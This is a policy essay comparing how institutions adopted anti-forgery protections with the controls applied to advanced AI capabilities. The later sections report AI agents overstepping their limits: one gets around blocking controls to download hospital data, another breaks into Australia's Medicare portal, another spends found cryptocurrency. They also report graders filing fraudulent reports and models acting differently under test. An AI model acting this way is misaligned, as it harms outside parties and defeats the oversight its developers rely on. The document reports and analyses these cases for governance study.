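| Replacement of SHA-1 | 2005 | None | 2013 | 2017 (3.5 years) | Forecast of attack costs | Website visitors |
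| DNA laboratory standards | 1987 | 1989 (error) | 1994 | 1998 (4 years) | Court challenges | Defendants |

Six of the protections came after the major forgery. Their median lead time was four to five years, but the median time from the forgery to general use was about ten years because institutions also took time to decide. Australia decided within a year and a half, while Britain tolerated forged pound coins for more than fifteen years.

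The five early protections had a median lead time of nine to twenty months, but deciding early probably didn't speed up the work. Authenticode and the euro rules applied to new things, so nobody had to replace anything already in use. The threaded small notes look quicker than they were because the table dates them from first issue.

### A visible disaster

The disaster explanation fits the polymer notes, the £5 note and the certificate logs, and it fits the DNA standards if the Castro hearing counts as a disaster. The five early cases are evidence against it, as is the Bank of England's failure to change its small notes during 24 years of forgery. American chip cards fit poorly because Visa announced its plan more than four years after the TJX theft.

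*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the best-known theory of when disasters change policy, which John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon described three streams: problems competing for attention, policies already worked out, and politics, such as the public mood. When the streams come together, a "policy window" opens and advocates can push a proposal through. A crisis can open a window, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) caution that most close before anyone uses them.

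Kingdon's theory explains the Bank of England's failure well. In 1818 the Bank had a serious problem and Parliament's attention, but its engraver could copy almost every proposed design. After SolarWinds, the policy window partly closed when the White House dropped its general requirement for suppliers' security statements less than two years after the first ones were due.

Thomas Birkland made the idea of a crisis easier to measure by defining a potential "focusing event". Such an event is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of harm to come. It affects a definable place or group, and officials and the public learn about it at almost the same time. Forgeries seldom meet the last condition, because a good forgery goes unnoticed and the institution that finds it may keep quiet. DigiNotar hid its break-in for more than a month, and the Bank of England avoided publicizing the flaws in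 German forgeries. The number of forged pound coins was what Kingdon called an indicator, a statistic that shows a problem growing.

The effects of a crisis also vary by field. Mowl, in notes for an MIT course, writes that Kingdon found crises drove transportation policy more than health policy. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Mowl, Birkland found that earthquakes led to debate about reducing the damage from future ones, while hurricanes led mainly to debate about relief. Birkland attributed the difference to earthquake specialists, who were more united and had proposals ready.

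The history of DNA testing looks more like that of earthquakes, because forensic scientists already had a working group before the Castro hearing. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly concludes from the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19 that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones from nothing.

Attention is also easier to get than reform. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of five diseases in the New York Times and the Congressional Record from 1995 to 2020 and compared them with the number of cases. COVID-19 greatly affected attention in both publications, but by early 2021 it had not led to lessons that officials could apply to similar hazards. Other disasters have clearly led to reform. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act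 of 1990.

Most of this research starts from well-known disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead compares 85 countries, including ones with few disasters. It uses governments' scores of their own progress on 22 disaster-protection activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. It compares the change in scores between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of each country's disasters. Scores rose in 63 countries, but countries with unusually many or severe disasters did not improve more than others. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative.

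Governments may rate themselves too highly in such scores, and four years may be too short to see a new law take effect. The move to polymer notes would have looked like no change for twenty years. The study still weakens the general claim that disasters lead to protection, because it includes the disasters after which little happened.

### A shift in liability

American chip cards are the best evidence that liability leads institutions to invest in protection, since many shops bought new terminals around the deadline Visa had set. The DNA standards fit this explanation loosely, since prosecutors began to lose evidence when laboratories did poor work. Altered checks are the reverse case, because the bank best placed to confirm the payee bears little of the loss.

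The other ten rows count against liability as a general explanation. In all of them the loss fell mainly on people who had no say in the choice of protection, yet the institution acted in nine. Central banks never had to reimburse holders for forged notes but had other reasons to act, such as seigniorage and public confidence. For software companies, users' trust probably mattered more than any legal duty. A liability rule therefore seems most useful where the institution has little reputation at stake, or where two groups are each waiting for the other to pay.

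### A forecast of cheaper copying

The American thread is the clearest case of a forecast leading to protection. The second clearest is the replacement of SHA-1, which came after cryptographers published estimates of what an attack would cost in a given year. The British forecast of 1939 was different because it concerned an enemy government that could afford to copy almost anything.

That forecast applied to every British note, but the Bank of England at first put a thread only in the two smallest, whose printing it was already changing. The £5 note, which needed a different paper to hold a thread, got one only after the Germans had forged it. Since the Bank and the forecast were the same for all the notes, the difference in timing probably came from the cost of changing each one.

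Other warnings led to nothing for years. Cryptographers warned about MD5 in 1996, but Microsoft accepted MD5 signatures in Windows until 2014. The break-ins at CCleaner and ASUS, both public by 2019, showed that attackers could get into a publisher's build or update system, but the government rules came only after SolarWinds. A forecast seems to work best when it gives a date or a price, and when someone can act on it without needing everyone else to change.

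### A scheduled redesign

The euro rules and Authenticode came with launches that had to happen anyway. The threaded small notes fit this pattern because they came with a new printing method. The replacement of SHA-1 fits too, because website certificates expire and their owners could change the hash function when they replaced them.

Australia's 1966 notes count against this explanation. The switch to decimal currency let the Reserve Bank of Australia add security features cheaply, but forgers copied the $10 note within the year. A scheduled redesign makes protection cheaper but not necessarily effective. The American government also gave up the regular redesigns it promised in 1996, and the first note of the present series has taken about 15 years. Polymer notes and the twelve-sided pound did not coincide with a scheduled redesign, and they needed new machinery.

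No single explanation fits all twelve rows. Disasters, deadlines and forecasts mostly explain when an institution began, while the cost of replacing what was already in use better explains how long it took. Late adopters often had the most to replace, so the table may make disasters look more important than they were.

### Steam boilers and the ozone layer

Two cases from outside forgery have opposite timing. Boiler explosions on American steamboats killed people for decades before Congress passed a law that worked. In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure engines, but the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The government then gave its first grant for technical research to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. By 1838, explosions had killed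 more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*.

The steamboat Moselle blew up at Cincinnati in April 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a law that July. The law required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and local judges chose the inspectors. Seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed another law in 1852, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The new law required pressure tests and licensed engineers.

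*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study, found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 law did not. It also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning and that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules, neither of which is apparent from the disasters and laws alone.

Regulation of factory boilers followed a similar course. In March 1905 an explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a national boiler code in 1911 and published it in 1915. South Carolina did not pass a boiler safety law until about a century after the explosion. The magazine of the National Board, an organization of boiler inspectors, ran an article on why it took so long.

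The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, came before most of the harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the protocol in September 1987, when few people had suffered from ozone loss because skin cancers take decades to appear. The original agreement called for halving CFC use by the end of the century, and within a few years the parties tightened it to a full phase-out.

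The protocol came 13 years after the first warning, and the first steamboat law came 14 years after the House debate. The delay over ozone did less harm because the damage from CFCs built up more slowly than the deaths from boilers.

The ozone case only partly supports the forecast explanation. In 1985, two years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which gave the public a striking image of the danger. Scientists had measured damage that people could not feel, and they had not yet settled its cause when governments signed. Cost also mattered. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favor of international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. The protocol also required the parties to review the science at least every four years, so governments could start with a partial cut instead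 of waiting for proof.

### The cases that are missing

The twelve cases are all famous, which biases the comparison toward institutions that acted late. Suppose 20 institutions are correctly warned of forgery and half of them adopt protection early. The ten without protection suffer major forgeries, which people remember, while little happens to the other ten. A historian who starts from the major forgeries finds only the ten late adopters and may conclude that institutions never act in time, although half of them did.

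In the same example, 40 of the 50 early adopters spent money on a threat that never came. Such spending is easy to forget and rarely recorded. The Bank of England's eight years of work on the Houblon notes is an exception, though even that was a response to real forgeries. Under the break-even formula, some spending that proves needless is still worthwhile, but a list of threats that came true can't show how much institutions have wasted.

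Prevented harm is also hard for voters to see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but, on average, showed no response to spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 in future damage. Later research, summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, suggests that voters do value preparation. Both findings can be true if people favor preparation when asked but seldom notice it when they vote.

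Later disasters also make earlier warnings look clearer than they were. A historian who knows about Flame can search backward and find the 1996 warning about MD5, but nobody searches for warnings about attacks that never came. If criminals ever use manufactured DNA, the 2009 paper that showed how to make it will look prophetic, but for now it is one of many warnings that no disaster has followed. A long gap between warning and decision in the table is therefore weak evidence of negligence, since officials at the time had to choose among warnings without knowing which were right.

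The rows are not independent, since three come from the Bank of England and seven concern currency. Some of the triggers also come from institutions' later accounts of their own motives. The Treasury, for example, had reasons to call its 1996 redesign "preemptive".

A better sample would start from warnings and follow each one forward, regardless of the outcome. Researchers could list every dated warning to a central bank since 1960, along with that year's counterfeiting rate, the age of the current notes and the cost of changing them. For each warning, they would record whether the bank acted within 15 years and whether the predicted forgery happened. They should define "warning" and "decision" before looking at the outcomes, and have someone who doesn't know the outcomes do the coding.

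This would take many more than twelve cases. To tell a 30 percent adoption rate from a 50 percent rate with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 90 warnings in each group. The world has around 180 currencies, and many have gone through several series of notes, so there may be enough cases. Finding records would be harder, because few central banks publish counterfeiting rates for the whole period, and fewer still publish the proposals they turned down.

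This is easier to test in software, because researchers can warn many publishers of the same weakness on the same day. The 2008 study of ten package managers came close to this design. A larger version could record how much each publisher would have to replace, and so separate the effect of that burden from the effect of the warning.

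## Controls on AI capabilities before a first serious incident

Researchers can track warnings about AI as events unfold, because the worst predicted harms have not happened. Since 2023, several developers have written down which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do if tests found them. Since 2025, laws in Europe and the United States have begun to require such plans. These controls count as early only if no incident of the kind they guard against has happened yet, and AI agents have already caused small incidents.

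### Serious and minor incidents

This section defines a serious AI incident by its severity. The test for a major forgery, whether it brings a public response, would set the bar too low because governments have already responded publicly to AI incidents that hurt nobody. The threshold used here comes from SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar for "severe harm", at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. No publicly known failure of an AI model has come close to California's figures.

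Minor incidents are common. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) did unauthorized things. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around the controls blocking it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The agent's written reasoning included several doubts about whether this was ethical. Another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI usually took months to discover or disclose them. The true number is probably much larger. Parekh (2026), a technology commentator, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes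 in late September.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government institute. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and it read program files and settings. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

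The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and sent the notice to an address for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. A rule that gave OpenAI 72 hours to report would have saved almost four weeks, but it could not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known about the breach.

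On November 10 the Australian government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalize companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report security incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. One asks agencies to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime for companies whose models cause harm that reasonable steps would have stopped. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

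The response came late relative to the breach, but much of it had been under discussion for years. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI in September 2024. In December 2025 it backed away from them and decided to rely on existing laws, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). In July 2026, before it knew of the breach, it promised national AI standards, with a bill in early 2027. Information Age reported that those plans dealt mainly with data centers' use of power and water and with payment for artists and writers. By September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the 2027 laws might include mandatory reporting of breaches. The breach therefore seems to have changed the bill's contents more than its timing.

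The plan is also incomplete. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. Independent testing is of little use if the testers know much less than the developer.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards. The developer tests each new model and, if it reaches the threshold, holds it back until the safeguards are ready. Similarly, an issuer might design a security feature now but print it only if forgers acquire a certain machine. The developer pays for the tests up front but for the safeguards only if a model needs them.

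OpenAI has two capability levels for each kind of danger it tracks. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

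Testers can easily underestimate a model. If a model can break into a certain kind of system once in 20 attempts, testers who let it try 20 times have a 36 percent chance of seeing no success (0.95²⁰), while 100 attempts reduce that chance to under 1 percent. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem. For these reasons, OpenAI treats a model as Critical if the company can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

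OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra, then an unreleased model, on the night of August 6, 2026, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated its test environments and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. It had published its framework in December 2023, two years and eight months before it needed this part of the framework.

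OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the delays and computing power that the safeguards required. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its monitoring system continuously checks the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

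OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to Astra's threshold and to a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Together, these events point to a gap in the original rule, which required safeguards for a model at the High level before release but not necessarily before internal use. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run that used tools. The Medicare breach also came from an internal agent. OpenAI had prepared mainly for customers who might misuse its models, but some incidents came from its own research.

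OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the announcement. ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported that the company limited the public version to defensive uses and was opening the advanced functions in stages to people who protect computer systems. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) emphasized that the company had released a model it considered very dangerous. Both descriptions are accurate, since the framework calls for safeguards but does not rule out releasing a Critical model. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company withdrew the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1, at the end of the month.

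GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped this unilateral commitment. The company argued that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

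OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after saying so publicly and checking that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. These clauses openly account for competition, but they weaken the promise most when several developers reach a dangerous ability at about the same time.

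### What the laws add

The voluntary frameworks became models for legislation, and GovAI traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to them. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the newest state laws.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
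|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | For the most powerful models: test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
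| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The state laws mostly make large developers disclose their promises and keep them. California lets each developer set its own thresholds for how dangerous a model may be. The developer can change them if it publishes its reasons, but it breaks the law if it ignores what it has published. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". A fine that small hardly affects a company's decisions, although the publicity might.

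Reporting duties also depend on the definition of an incident. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. The EU's voluntary code of practice covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches, and sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

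Houston's DNA laboratory went years without an outside examination, a weakness that Illinois's audit requirement addresses. But auditors will mostly compare a company's conduct with its own framework, so a company can satisfy them more easily by promising less.

### Assessors inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year sees the files that the organization provides, and a dishonest DNA analyst in Colorado evaded such checks for years. Two developers have begun to give outsiders closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,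 which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Assessors with this kind of access could see how a company handles an incident as it happens, and might have asked why a known breach of a government server went unreported for 29 days. They could also check the automated graders that companies use to evaluate their models. Forlini describes an OpenAI grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings on October 6. In the hospital data case, another grader had marked some of the agent's answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that such graders may have rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which makes models more likely to cheat again.

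Comparing the assessors to bank examiners overstates their power. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and the examiners' agency can order it to change. The assessors are there by agreement, cover only the companies that invited them, and can publish findings but can't compel changes. They still have far better access than outsiders had before, and a law is easier to write around a practice that two companies have already tried.

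### The case for acting early

The history of banknotes most directly supports the argument that work on controls should start early because they take years to put in place. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine a maker of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. Australia will have taken over two years to get from its proposed guardrails to a bill. If a model with a dangerous ability is two years away, a legislature that starts work only when the model appears will have its controls in place too late.

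OpenAI took 27 days to add safeguards for Astra, but it had already spent years on the tests, the monitoring methods and the definition of the threshold. It also had to protect only its own servers. Protecting a model against theft by a foreign government may require changes to buildings, hardware and hiring, which take much longer.

Waiting for an incident before adding controls is less useful when the incident can't be undone, because the value of waiting depends on being able to act afterward. Britain could withdraw its round pound and make every fake worthless within seven months. But once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, have been published or stolen, the developer can't recall the copies.

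The harm also falls largely on outsiders. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer and had no say in how the company tested its agents. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an incident that would do $200 billion in damage. The safeguards are worth their cost to society if the chance without them is above 1 percent, but a developer that expects to pay only a tenth of the damage would buy them only if it were above 10 percent. Bankruptcy limits what any company can pay, so a developer's share of the damage from the largest incidents may be small even under strict liability.

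### The case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why technology is hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. People often cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason for early control, because change gets harder with time, but society's early ignorance of the harm is the best argument for waiting. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs that they were wrong.

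Early rules have often targeted the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by its uses, such as hiring or border control, and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for those models during negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a measure that is easy to check but only loosely tied to danger. Sara Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. A developer with a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover. Australia's July 2026 plan concentrated on data centers and copyright, a month after an agent had broken into a government server.

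An early control can also guard against a threat that does not arrive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Far more capable models are now free to download. Withholding GPT-2 did little harm because OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time. Collingridge recommended this kind of control. A licensing law based on GPT-2's abilities would have been harder to undo.

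Some critics object to governing by anticipation at all. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, writing about nanotechnology in *If and Then* (2007), complained that speculative ethics begins with an "if" and soon treats the imagined consequence as a present problem, which draws attention away from real ones. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect obstacles outside the model to hold back most dangerous uses, so they would invest in making society more resilient, for example by fixing software flaws faster. They also fear that limits on who may build or use powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies.

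Nordmann's objection has less force against a capability threshold than against most anticipatory rules, since testers can check whether the "if" has been met and the expensive obligations begin only afterward. The rules committee that kept Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve also prepared a text in advance, but it didn't say how many cases would make it act. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer. The flaws that Astra could find exist whether or not OpenAI restricts Astra, and another developer's model will find them later. Restriction therefore mostly gives defenders time, and its value depends on how much they fix.

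People who want controls now and people who prefer to wait could agree on tests, incident reports and outside assessors. These measures cost little, are easy to change and produce the information that those who prefer to wait say they need. The two sides disagree mainly about limits on training and release, where a mistake in either direction has serious consequences.

### Whether a warning shot would help

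In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is an incident alarming enough to change people's minds but not a catastrophe. Someone who expects one has less reason to worry about the lack of rules today.

The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass a good reform that had already been proposed but was not designed for the problem thalidomide exposed. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. When the story broke in July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver had a drug bill that had run into trouble in Congress, and by October a version of it was law. It required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them, but thalidomide had been a failure of safety, and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law.

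Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would be no clear signal to act. In his account, a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the room because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, whereas people can explain away each new development in AI. The Medicare breach is some evidence against the strongest form of this view. Its effects were minor, but within two months of becoming public it had helped to add a safety regulator to the AI laws that Australia was already planning. The evidence would be stronger if the Australian bill had passed.

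Small incidents may also cause less concern as they accumulate. The public could learn from nineteen published cases, with many more under review, that agents misbehave and that little comes of it. People would then track the number of incidents but tolerate them, as Britain tolerated forged pound coins for more than fifteen years. Smaller incidents also won't necessarily come before a serious one. A model might help someone make a biological weapon without first giving a warning such as a break-in at a statistics website.

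Laws written just after a warning shot may also discourage developers from looking for failures. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and it told Services Australia although no law plainly required it to. If Australia makes such failures a crime, a developer that doesn't search its records will have less to report. A "failure to prevent" offense could reduce this problem if courts treated regular searches as one of the reasonable steps a company must take.

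The quality of the response to an incident seems to depend on what people have prepared beforehand. Earthquakes led to debate about prevention partly because specialists had proposals ready, while the first American steamboat law failed in part because nobody had defined a safe boiler. If so, the frameworks, the state laws and the embedded assessors would also give legislators something tested to strengthen, even if they are too weak to prevent a serious incident.

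### How far forgery is a guide

Central banks can measure counterfeiting by counting fake notes, but a similar count of AI incidents would be a much poorer measure of harm. If OpenAI had found 20,000 unauthorized actions in 2 billion runs, the rate would be 10 ppm, the same as for Australian banknotes in 2019. But a fake $20 note costs its holder $20, while an agent's unauthorized action may do no harm or shut down a hospital, so a few extreme cases could account for nearly all the harm. A dangerous ability is also hard to count, because it exists in every copy of a model before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimates of the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and loss of control. Those estimates are forecasts, and there is no measured rate like the one for counterfeits to correct them.

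Each country's currency has one issuer, which can choose a security feature and put it on every note. Card payments had a similar advantage, because a rule from Visa reached every bank and shop in its network. AI has many competing developers, some of whom give their models away, and no company can set rules for all of them. The EU comes nearest, because it can set conditions for selling in its market, but it can't stop anyone from downloading a model published elsewhere.

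The comparison is closer on who bears the loss, which falls on the holder of a fake note or the outsider whose systems an agent breaks into. Central banks still protected their notes to maintain demand for them. AI developers have a similar motive only where customers care about safety and can judge it. Customers cared about Astra's security, but few would have known or minded that an internal agent had visited a government website.

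Safeguards for AI need to change faster than those for banknotes, but they can also be easier to change. The present American banknotes have taken 15 years to redesign, and any protection that slow would be useless for AI, where OpenAI revised its assessment of Astra in a few days. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change a safeguard for every user at once, whereas old banknotes stay in circulation after a redesign. Thresholds go out of date as quickly as the models do. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes reflect learning, but others, such as the end of the unilateral pause commitment, loosened a promise as the time to keep it approached.

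Controls on AI may have to work against the AI itself as well as the people using it. In the Medicare case, nobody asked the agent to break in. Protections for banknotes, checks and DNA laboratories have only had to work against people.

The closest precedent for controls on AI capabilities is the voluntary controls that stop color copiers and Photoshop from reproducing money, since they too limit what people can do with a general-purpose tool. Copier makers had an easier task in one respect, because central banks could print a mark on their notes for copiers to detect, while dangerous requests carry no such mark. A request to find the flaw in a server reads the same whether it comes from the server's owner or from a thief. OpenAI's staged release of Astra deals with this by restricting who may use the advanced functions, so access depends on authenticating the user. A thief with a defender's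 password would get the same access, much as the worms in npm's packages were able to publish under their victims' names.
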